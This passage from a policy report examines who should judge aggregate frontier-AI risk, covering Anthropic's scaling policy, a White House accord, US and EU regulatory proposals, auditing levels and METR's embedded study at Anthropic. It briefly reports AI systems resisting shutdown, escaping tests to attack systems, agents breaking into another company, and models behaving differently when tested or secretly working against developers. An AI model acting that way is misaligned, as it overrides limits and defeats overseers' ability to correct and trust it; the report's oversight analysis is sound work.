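Anthropic can also change the rules. In the first version of its policy, it promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations on its own. The blogger Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after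 consulting the Trust. Anthropic made the changes openly and publishes a log of them, but a company that is accountable only under its own policy can lower its standard when meeting it becomes burdensome.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits. First, each company monitors the capabilities and behaviour of its models during training and use, including dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and the risk that a model breaks into other systems. Second, an internal team checks whether those controls work and the company is fixing the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same assessment. Fourth, an independent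 committee of the board receives both sets of findings and ensures that the company acts on them.

The four layers are similar to Commitment 8. The main difference is that none of them involves naming an executive who owns each risk. Six large companies have adopted the layers, which suggests that this division of labour is no longer controversial.

The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but it provides for no penalties and no federal agency to supervise compliance. The companies do not have to publish the results of their audits. There are also no standards for who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor should test or how, so two companies could both report a successful audit after very different examinations.

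The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the Federal Trade Commission could still act against a signatory that breaks its public commitments. Courts might also come to treat the four layers as normal industry practice and judge other developers by them. That would take lawsuits and probably years, and in the meantime a new developer that had not signed could ignore the Accord. It is also unclear who would decide whether a company's controls were "robust", the Accord's word.

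### Regulating the company as a whole

A law could make these internal arrangements compulsory, but it would have to specify what it covers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that it should cover large AI developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses.

Laws about AI models need a way to identify the dangerous ones. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 mathematical operations, with a cost threshold added later. In the month of the veto, OpenAI introduced o1, which improved its answers by computing for longer after each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it did better than many leading models at mathematics and programming. If a law referred directly to dangerous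 abilities instead, a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for them.

One problem with laws that regulate how AI models are used is that a bank using a model can seldom tell whether the model learned during training to deceive people. Such laws can also burden people who pose little danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that a Texas bill, HB 1709, might have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

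One proposed alternative, offered as an illustration, would apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general AI. Such a company might have to disclose regularly what dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems, released or not. Financial regulators already impose different requirements on banks according to characteristics such as size, because a bank's products change quickly and their safety depends on how the whole bank behaves.

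Making each developer responsible would cover risks that an assessment of one model would miss. Suppose a developer has a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass its own test, but the two could be dangerous together. Model tests also would not reveal that someone had stolen the method for training a powerful model, or that the company had quietly abolished its safety committee.

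The proposal would also cover Alder's unreleased model, which nobody in the earlier responsibility chart had to assess. A duty that began with Alder's spending would apply while the model was still in internal use.

Companies might try to split themselves into smaller firms to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be easy to detect because there are few frontier developers, and courts already have ways to treat related firms as one. They worry more about dangerous models from companies behind the frontier, which a high threshold would leave out, and admit they have no very good answer. They also leave open how strict the rules should be, from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants receive. Regulating the company is therefore compatible with a powerful regulator and need not leave the final judgement to the developer.

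### Where a company's duty ends

The main objection to this view is that even a conscientious developer answers only for its own models. Signatories of the European Commission's Code assign responsibility for "the systemic risks stemming from their models". The Code lists interactions with other AI models, including a tendency to collude with them, among the possible sources of risk a company should consider. Birch would therefore have to think about what its agent might do after reading text from Alder's model, but without seeing Alder's internal records. Neither company would have to work out the combined fraud from all ten developers' models.

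Defenders of developer responsibility can reply that contracts, industry forums and liability extend a company's duty beyond its own products.

Contracts work best where one company supplies another. A developer can forbid certain uses, require a customer to report incidents, and agree with the customer on who will test the combined system. The Code encourages such agreements for sharing information about risk, and at Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts to see whether they fit the safety policy. Contracts could close many gaps between a developer and a deployer. They would not help when a criminal writes letters with Alder's chatbot and imitates voices with Birch's, because the two companies may have no dealings with each other and the criminal will ignore the terms of use.

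Rival developers can meet in an industry forum. The companies that signed the Accord agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and the Code encourages developers to share methods for testing models. If ten companies measured residual fraud the same way, somebody could at least add up the results. However, a voluntary forum cannot compel its members to hand over records, and they would also face the volunteer's dilemma over who should pay for a joint study.

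Liability is the most forceful of the three because it can make a company pay for harm to people it has no contract with. American developers already have a general common-law duty to take reasonable care. SB 1047 would have made that duty more specific for disasters that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and allowed California's attorney general to sue for damages. A developer that expects to pay for a foreseeable harm has a reason to look for it, even if the harm also involves another company's product.

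This depends on whether victims can prove who caused their losses. Suppose Alder's residual fraud costs the public $100,000 a year, but victims can trace only a fifth of that to Alder. Alder would then expect to pay $20,000 a year, so it would lose money by spending $50,000 a year on a filter that stopped all the fraud, even though the filter would prevent $100,000 in losses. Proof is likely to be hardest when several models contribute to the same harm, which is also when no single developer's assessment is enough. Some proposals would address this by sharing liability among developers.

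The three extensions therefore help considerably with risks between companies that already deal with each other, but much less with aggregate risk. A contract or a court judgment might make Alder more careful about its share of the fraud, but neither gives Alder the other nine companies' data or a duty to assess the total. Anthropic itself expects that the best arrangement would probably give third parties, rather than developers, the last word. These third parties would oversee all the relevant frontier developers and decide which of them must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough.

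## The case for one public body, and the case for several with a coordinator

If someone other than the developers is to make the final judgment on risk, a public authority is an obvious candidate, because a company cannot order its rivals to open their records. Supporters of public oversight disagree about how many authorities there should be. Some want one body responsible for assessing the risks of all frontier AI. Others would leave most of the work to the existing regulators of banking, medicine, energy and other fields, and appoint a coordinator to look for risks that none of them covers.

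### What one body could do

Suppose each of the ten companies in the fraud example reports the 20 frauds a year that get past its filter. The reports add up to 200 frauds and losses of $1,000,000. But if half of the frauds involved two companies' products and both companies counted them, there were only about 133 frauds and losses of $667,000. The total could also be too low, since a criminal might combine a letter and an imitated voice that each looked harmless to the company that supplied it. Somebody would have to match the companies' records to find the actual number.

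A body with the legal power to demand those records would not have to wait for all ten companies to agree.

A single body would also be easier to blame than Buzbee's overlapping regulators. If one authority had to publish an annual estimate of the combined fraud and failed to, legislators and journalists would know whom to question.

The choice between one public body and several depends on exactly what they have to do. A regulator required to check each developer's models could do so conscientiously and still never assess the models' combined effects. Existing laws and current proposals are much clearer about checking individual developers than about assessing the total risk across them.

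### The EU's AI Office

The European Union comes closest to having a single body. The AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for developers of general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. National authorities still supervise most of the products that companies build with those models.

Articles 91 to 93 of the Act set out the Office's powers. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is following the rules, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can ask for access to the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover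 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can formally start this process by sending the Office a "qualified alert". The panel may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or if it thinks a model meets the conditions for the Act's strictest rules on general-purpose models. It must give its reasons and describe the relevant facts. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, after informing a board of representatives from the member states.

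The Commission does not have to act on an alert. But the panel's letter would be evidence that the Office knew about the danger, so officials who did nothing could not later plead ignorance, one of the excuses Thompson describes. The panel also avoids one of the disincentives Buzbee describes, because it can raise a problem without having to solve it.

However, an alert concerns a particular model. The panel could probably send one about Birch's agent based on how it responds to text from Alder's model. An alert would be harder to use for fraud committed through ten companies' products when none of them stands out. The Office could use its powers to collect much of the information needed to assess that kind of risk, but Articles 90 to 93 do not require it to do the assessment.

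The Office's powers cover general-purpose models but leave out some specialised ones. LawAI, a research institute, argues that a German AI security institute, if Germany creates one, should also cover specialised models that could pose comparable risks, such as genome models that somebody might use to design a new pathogen. A body that oversees every frontier developer can therefore still miss a serious danger from a small biology company.

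### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

In the United States, the most ambitious proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Both bills would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

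*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the proposal from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the department as a cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers. The department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervise the removal of capabilities such as resisting a shutdown command. Its monitoring would presumably cover models in internal use, such as Alder's.

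The bills would also ban superintelligence, which they define broadly as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields or could disempower humanity. Developers would have to pause work on advanced systems until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The House version generally counts a system as advanced if its training took at least 10^25 operations, and the department's secretary would adjust that threshold every year.

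A delay in writing safety rules normally leaves the public exposed while companies carry on. Under these bills, the pause would make the companies wait, which would give them a strong reason to want the department adequately funded and staffed. However, a president who opposed AI development could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who supported it could rush through weak rules.

The department is easier to defend as a way to assess aggregate risk than as a way to enforce a ban on superintelligence. Someone could support a single department with access to every developer's systems and still think the ban was unnecessary or impossible to enforce. The bills combine the department with the ban, so a vote on them would be weak evidence of how many legislators support the department itself.

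### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would create a less powerful authority. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House on 23 July. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and receive reports from developers, while the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model in an emergency.

The duties grow with the size of the company:

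| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework; pay for an annual audit; send the Under Secretary a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months |
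| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Retain a licensed outside organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer, including those about internal use. One official would therefore see how all the large developers judged the risks from their unreleased models.

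The bill's definition of catastrophic risk limits what that official would look for. The risk has to come from a developer's model and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident also has to be of a listed type, such as help with a biological weapon or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight. If AI agents carried out 300,000 separate thefts of $5,000 each, victims would lose $1.5 billion, but no single incident would come close to the threshold.

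The standard for acceptable risk also applies to one model at a time. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Ten models could each pass and still be dangerous together, because the comparison does not clearly cover how they affect one another.

From 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress an annual report with combined, anonymous information about developers' safety incidents. This is the closest the main reporting provisions come to a total for all developers. The report would show whether incidents were becoming more common, but it would not measure the remaining risk. The Under Secretary could also use the developers' confidential reports to estimate that risk, but would not be required to.

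It is also unclear whether the office could handle its workload. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill creates the Under Secretary in a single line among its definitions. The bill authorises no budget and no special power to hire technical experts, although several sets of rules would be due within 180 days. An earlier draft gave most of this work to an existing government centre, with $100 million a year for three years. Unless the sponsors restore the money, the Under Secretary would be much like the owner in the volunteer's dilemma who has the title but no budget.

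### Many proposals for a single body

The bills differ on which body should be in charge. Senator Mark Warner has proposed that NIST lead the testing of AI models, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's overview, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes a bill from Senator Josh Hawley that would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing. In June 2026, Representative Luz Rivas proposed a new department, according to WTFVote's *To establish the Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

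Each sponsor might see their proposal as creating a single body, but Congress could create several by passing more than one proposal. A statute would then need to specify which body assessed the total residual risk.

None of these bills was law in mid-November 2026. Crowell & Moring count 11 co-sponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act, and expect the new Democratic majorities in Congress to press for rules on frontier models. But the president is a Republican, so the scope and timing of any law are uncertain. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

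### What the US executive has assigned

Without a new law, the president chooses which officials assess residual risk across developers. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing of new models, but includes measures against national security risks.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and co-wrote the earlier proposal to regulate AI developers as companies, thinks the administration has introduced licensing anyway. In June 2026, Trump signed an order on cybersecurity and AI that set up a testing programme for frontier models. The programme was supposed to be voluntary. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball writes that the government then withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT 5.6 to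 a small group of companies at the government's request.

According to Ball, nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval, not even the officials who gave it. In this report's terms, the government was deciding whether residual risk was acceptable without stating its risk tolerance. Ball's essay is one critic's account of a few weeks in June, and it includes a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views.

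The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, would be a natural place for technical expertise. It has made voluntary agreements with developers to test their models for dangers to national security, such as help with cyberattacks, but these agreements do not give it the power to demand every developer's records. Ball writes that senior officials dismissed a new head of CAISI within days, and that its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the spring. The LessWrong post also mentions the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano.

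Some members of Congress want to give the centre a firmer legal basis. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation by statute, but the FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI.

In October 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The appointment gives the public someone to question about frontier AI. To take responsibility for aggregate risk, though, the Force would also need authority, including a way to get records from unwilling companies.

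### Too broad and too powerful

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball supports some government oversight but opposes a single licensing body like the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. He argues that the risks from a general-purpose technology are too varied for one body to handle. Specialists in biological weapons, bank fraud and power grid failures may know little about each other's fields.

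He also objects that a licensing body would hold too much power over a fundamental technology. AI companies and opponents of AI would both pressure it, and whichever side won could impose its preferences on the whole economy. In his later essay, he adds that a bad future is much more likely if only a narrow group has access to frontier AI, since that group would probably be people and institutions that are already powerful, including the federal government. He prefers transparency laws, specialised government testing, and a network of private organisations that check developers' claims.

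However, a public body could assess risk without having the power to license or block products. It could demand records from ten developers and publish an estimate of the total fraud committed with their products. Banking regulators could then decide whether to restrict transfers, and legislators could decide whether the total was tolerable. Such a body would be much less threatening than a licensing agency, but easier to ignore.

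A legislature can also limit the power to block. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional emergency order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could appeal to the courts. If Ball is right about June 2026, the government restricted models even without a licensing law. Clear legal criteria and time limits might have left officials with less power.

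The objection about breadth is harder to answer. Legislators can give a body a short list of dangers, as the FRONTIER Act does, and the body can hire experts in each. But a shorter list leaves more risks for somebody else to assess. A body that covered everything would have to borrow most of its expertise from other regulators, and would then begin to look like a coordinator.

### Expertise in many places

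The case for several bodies starts with the expertise of existing regulators. A banking supervisor already knows how criminals move stolen money, which delays on transfers customers will accept, and which banks ignore warnings. A new AI agency would need years to learn this, and a separate agency for each new technology would have to learn it again.

ICLE's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, a reply to Ball from an American law and economics centre, argues that people wrongly treat AI as a single thing to govern. On this view, policymakers should first identify where a risk arises and then choose a remedy for that point. For example, the best way to prevent a fraud might be to delay bank transfers, which would work whichever chatbot the criminal used, if any.

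In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca), the researcher Brent Mittelstadt suggested dividing the work by type of issue. A general regulator could handle questions that arise in every sector, such as how companies collect and reuse data, and sector regulators the rest. He thought either one regulator or several could work with enough expertise and resources. This division is sensible for known issues, but someone still has to decide which regulator should handle new ones.

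The United Kingdom has tried relying on its existing regulators. In a March 2023 white paper, the government asked them to apply a common set of principles to AI in their own fields, with a central government team to monitor risks across the economy. The regulators for competition, communications, data protection and finance also meet in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum helps them coordinate, but it has no legal powers of its own, so it cannot order any of them to take on a neglected risk.

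Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights rejected this approach in September 2026, when it called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A single regulator would give people one place to complain about AI, which matters to someone who does not know whether a harmful decision came from a bank, an employer or the company that supplied the software. But it could handle individual complaints very well without assessing aggregate risk, such as what several developers' models might do together in the future.

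### When overlap makes a system safer

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau challenged the belief that two public bodies doing similar work must be wasteful. A system with overlapping parts can be more reliable than any of its parts, because one may work when another fails.

Suppose five reviewers examine a set of risks, and each misses one in five. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss the same risk is:

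0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

This is about 0.03 per cent, or one risk in 3,125. A single reviewer who was right 80 per cent of the time would miss 625 of those 3,125.

Now suppose all five reviewers use the same method, which misses one risk in five. They will all miss the same risks, so the chance of a given risk going undetected is 20 per cent. The last four reviewers add cost and a false sense of security without finding any more risks.

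Real reviewers probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 per cent of risks, 10 per cent because a flaw in the shared method hides them from everybody and another 10 per cent through independent mistakes. All five will then miss a risk about 10 per cent of the time, and adding five more reviewers would make almost no difference. Two reviewers with the same 20 per cent miss rate but completely unrelated methods would do better than all ten, because they would both miss a risk only 4 per cent of the time.

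For AI, this means several regulators are much more useful if they look at different kinds of evidence. A banking regulator could study payments, a telecommunications regulator could study calls, and an AI agency could test the models. If all three relied on the developers' capability tests, they would all miss whatever those tests miss. A coordinator could make this worse by asking them all to use one standard method so that the results are easier to add up.

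The calculation also assumes that all five reviewers do the work. In the earlier volunteer's dilemma with five bodies, each acted only 44 per cent of the time. If each reviewer looks at a risk that often, and finds it 80 per cent of the time when it does, all five will miss it about 11 per cent of the time. That is over 300 times the earlier figure of 0.03 per cent, though still better than the 20 per cent missed by one reviewer who always looks.

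Overlapping regulators can also block more safe products. If five regulators each wrongly object to one safe product in ten, independently of one another, and any one of them can block a product, together they will block 41 per cent of safe products. It may therefore be better to have several bodies search for risks and only one decide what to do about them.

### What 272 experts thought

The survey by Saeri and colleagues provides some evidence about who experts think should do this work. Participants from 37 countries took part between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. They assessed only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people answered on each risk. For each risk, they rated seven groups from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible").

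Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks, and governance actors did for most. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One participant argued that affected people have neither the agency nor the leverage to reduce the risks.

Saeri and colleagues write that shared responsibility can provide defence in depth, in which several groups each add safeguards and one may stop what another misses. They also warn that it can create an "accountability sink", in which responsibility shared by many becomes "responsibility held by none". The list of responsible parties could be the same in both cases.

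They also warn that the two groups with the most responsibility, developers and regulators, could weaken at the same time. Competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage and tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules. In terms of Landau's argument, competition is a shared cause of failure, so the two groups together would provide less protection than two independent safeguards, even if each looked fairly strong alone.

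They would keep the main responsibility with developers and governance actors, and treat everyone else's efforts as extra layers. This is reasonable, but it does not settle how many public bodies there should be. Governance actors were a single category in the survey, so an expert who wanted one powerful agency could have given the same rating as one who wanted twenty regulators.

The ratings have other limits. Participants gave one overall score, which did not separate a group's ability to act from its duty to act. Some had put themselves forward for the survey, and 79 per cent of the sample came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues also think disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so better data would not resolve it.

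### A registry of plans

A coordinator could find some gaps by asking each organisation what it would do if something went wrong. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a Scenario Response Registry for this purpose. Most safety policies focus on preventing accidents, and Mengesha argues that they leave organisations without a clear idea of how the others would respond if prevention failed.

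An independent, rotating panel of technical experts would first write a library of dangerous scenarios. One scenario might be that Alder's unreleased model escapes from a test and uses machines rented from a cloud provider to attack a hospital's computers.

Developers, cloud providers, operators of important infrastructure and government agencies would then file plans in a standard format. In each plan, the organisation would state what would trigger action, what it would do, and which resources it had set aside. Each of the invented plans below could look sensible to the organisation that wrote it.

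| Organisation | If | Then | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Its monitoring detects the escape | It shuts down the model and tells the regulator | A team on call day and night |
| Cloud provider | Alder asks for help | It disconnects the rented machines | Night staff |
| Hospital | Its computers fail | It switches to paper records | Printed forms and staff training |
| Regulator | Alder reports the escape | It warns other possible victims | A duty officer |

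Next, a public authority would compare the plans and find that the cloud provider and the regulator are both waiting for Alder. If Alder's monitoring misses the escape, the hospital will be the first to notice that something is wrong, but its plan does not include telling anyone. The authority could suggest that the hospital call the regulator, and that the regulator be able to contact the cloud provider directly.

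The organisations would then practise their plans in drills. A drill might reveal that the cloud provider's night staff cannot disconnect a customer without a manager's approval, which nobody had written down. The panel would update its scenarios after drills and real incidents, and the organisations would revise their plans.

With this process, the panel could find a risk that separate responsibility charts would omit, because it would consider what could go wrong before asking who had a plan for it.

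Mengesha suggests several ways to make organisations take their plans seriously. Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A company could also post a bond, a sum of money it would lose if it failed to act when the trigger it had set occurred. A simpler version would need only a set of scenarios, some organisations willing to file plans, a body to review them and regular exercises.

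One argument for the registry comes from climate research. In experiments on avoiding a climate disaster, players invest much less in a common defence when they do not know where the dangerous threshold lies, even if they would all prefer to cooperate. Mengesha attributes this to uncertainty about what the others will do, which published plans could reduce. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments varied what players knew about the threshold, whereas a registry would tell participants more about one another's plans and might leave the threshold just as uncertain.

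Mengesha thinks that a country, a pair of allies or a group of companies could start its own registry without waiting for one worldwide authority, provided that the procedures were compatible enough to connect later. Even a partial registry would help its members predict one another's behaviour. This is an advantage over a single body, which may need a new law before it can act.

The registry could fail in several ways. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, perhaps because companies or officials had influenced it. Organisations might file impressive plans they could not carry out, or stop preparing because they thought a filed plan was enough. If the registry were voluntary, it would also have no plan from a developer that refused to take part, and that might well be the plan the others most needed to see.

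A registry also mainly limits the damage after safeguards fail. It could reveal that nobody had planned for fraud that uses several companies' products, and help the banks and developers agree on who would call whom. The coordinator would still need to match records from different companies to estimate how much of that fraud there was. It could ask for the records, but if the companies refused, it would need much the same legal power as the single body.

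## The case for outside auditors and for shared liability

Outside auditors can obtain some of these records by agreement, without a new law. A developer may show an auditor information it would never show a rival, provided a contract keeps it confidential. Supporters think auditors who are new to a system and have no stake in its launch will find problems that the developer's own risk owner misses. Shared liability, a related proposal, would make rival developers pay part of the cost of one another's disasters, which would give them a reason to look for problems too.

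### What an outsider adds

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give several reasons to distrust a developer's assessment of itself. Its staff cannot foresee everything that might go wrong once other people use a model, and managers who want to launch may press them to narrow their tests or approve the results early. People who work closely together may also stop voicing doubts. Some evidence suggests that outsiders help. Government institutes in the UK and the US have tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed.

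An auditor that works with several companies can also compare them and pass on good methods. Brundage and colleagues argue that without such comparisons, risks across the industry are hard to detect until something fails. But an auditor can compare companies without adding up their risks. It could establish that Alder's fraud filter is better than Birch's without estimating how much fraud the two let through together.

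Outsiders often used to test only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model may do serious damage while the company uses it internally. Much also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by questioning a finished model, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer, to have the same access as employees.

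These advocates have an interest in the outcome. Apollo Research would do some of this work, and several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* belong to organisations that assess AI companies. This does not make their argument wrong, but it is reasonable to ask for evidence that more access leads to better findings.

### Four levels of assurance

An "audit" can be anything from a week of testing to a long investigation of a whole company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence to place in an audit.

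| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Largely information from the company | The system has certain properties, if that information is correct |
| AAL-2 | Systems and the wider risks in the company | More non-public information and fewer of the company's statements | A broader judgement about the company, with fewer assumptions |
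| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Mostly direct checks | A judgement that takes little on trust |
| AAL-4 | The same range, in enough depth to detect deliberate deception | Checks that would expose a dishonest company | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important |

AAL-1 is roughly the highest level that AI auditors reach now. The proposal recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI, and recommends that the companies with the most advanced systems aim for AAL-2 soon. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, so every audit still depends to some extent on the developer's honesty.

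In an AAL-1 audit of the filter that is supposed to stop 90 per cent of frauds, the auditor might send it thousands of fraudulent requests and confirm the figure, but would be trusting that customers have the same filter. In an AAL-2 audit, the auditor might interview engineers and learn that some large customers are exempt. Only an AAL-4 audit could rule out that the company had built a special filter for the test.

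Auditors need more access at higher audit levels. This can include the inner workings of models, the training process, records of how the company uses its computers, board papers and interviews with staff. To protect its secrets, the company might show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on company premises. An audit's conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks if the company changes its product, so the report should state which changes would invalidate it.

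Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because testing one component can give a false impression of the overall risk, which depends on how software, hardware and management work together. A chatbot might pass every test while a thief copies it from a badly protected server or a manager switches off its filter to please a customer. A company-wide audit would also cover models in internal use, such as Alder's.

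Such an audit would still cover only one company. The proposal lists four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. None of them is specifically about harm that several developers' systems cause together.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026 METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Faster development matters for residual risk because it leaves less time to build and test safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

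Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access. METR's summary, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The interviews covered a wide range of topics agreed beforehand, but left out the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic also withheld data that METR wanted.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR thought Anthropic's use of AI probably caused most of the acceleration. It found no major obstacle to further progress over the next year, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times as it received more information.

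An outsider was useful here partly because employees' impressions are a poor guide to productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR's estimate for the company as a whole was far lower.

The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes a detailed description of the data and, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended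 on it. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but must trust METR about what the removed material shows.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially valuable and could help other developers speed up too. This is a fairly good reason to keep the details from the public and rivals, but a weaker one for withholding them from a regulator that can protect confidential information.

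METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version with a central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators.

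METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is good evidence for outside auditing, because a reader of the public version alone would have had little reason to suspect that the models were so close to that threshold.

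METR's task was to study Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that one version of METR's calculation included other developers' models, which reduced the estimated acceleration to 1.4. METR included them to check its figure for Anthropic, not to determine whether several companies were speeding one another up or what danger that might create.

### Four agreements with OpenAI

McCandlish described METR's study as separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise that month, after OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July. He said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

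Later in September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles include time for a company to fix problems before anyone publishes the findings. The delay can keep attackers from exploiting a flaw, but it also gives the company some influence over when the public hears bad news.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

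| Evaluator | What it assesses | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers who work at OpenAI and analyse the models' internal workings | Mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
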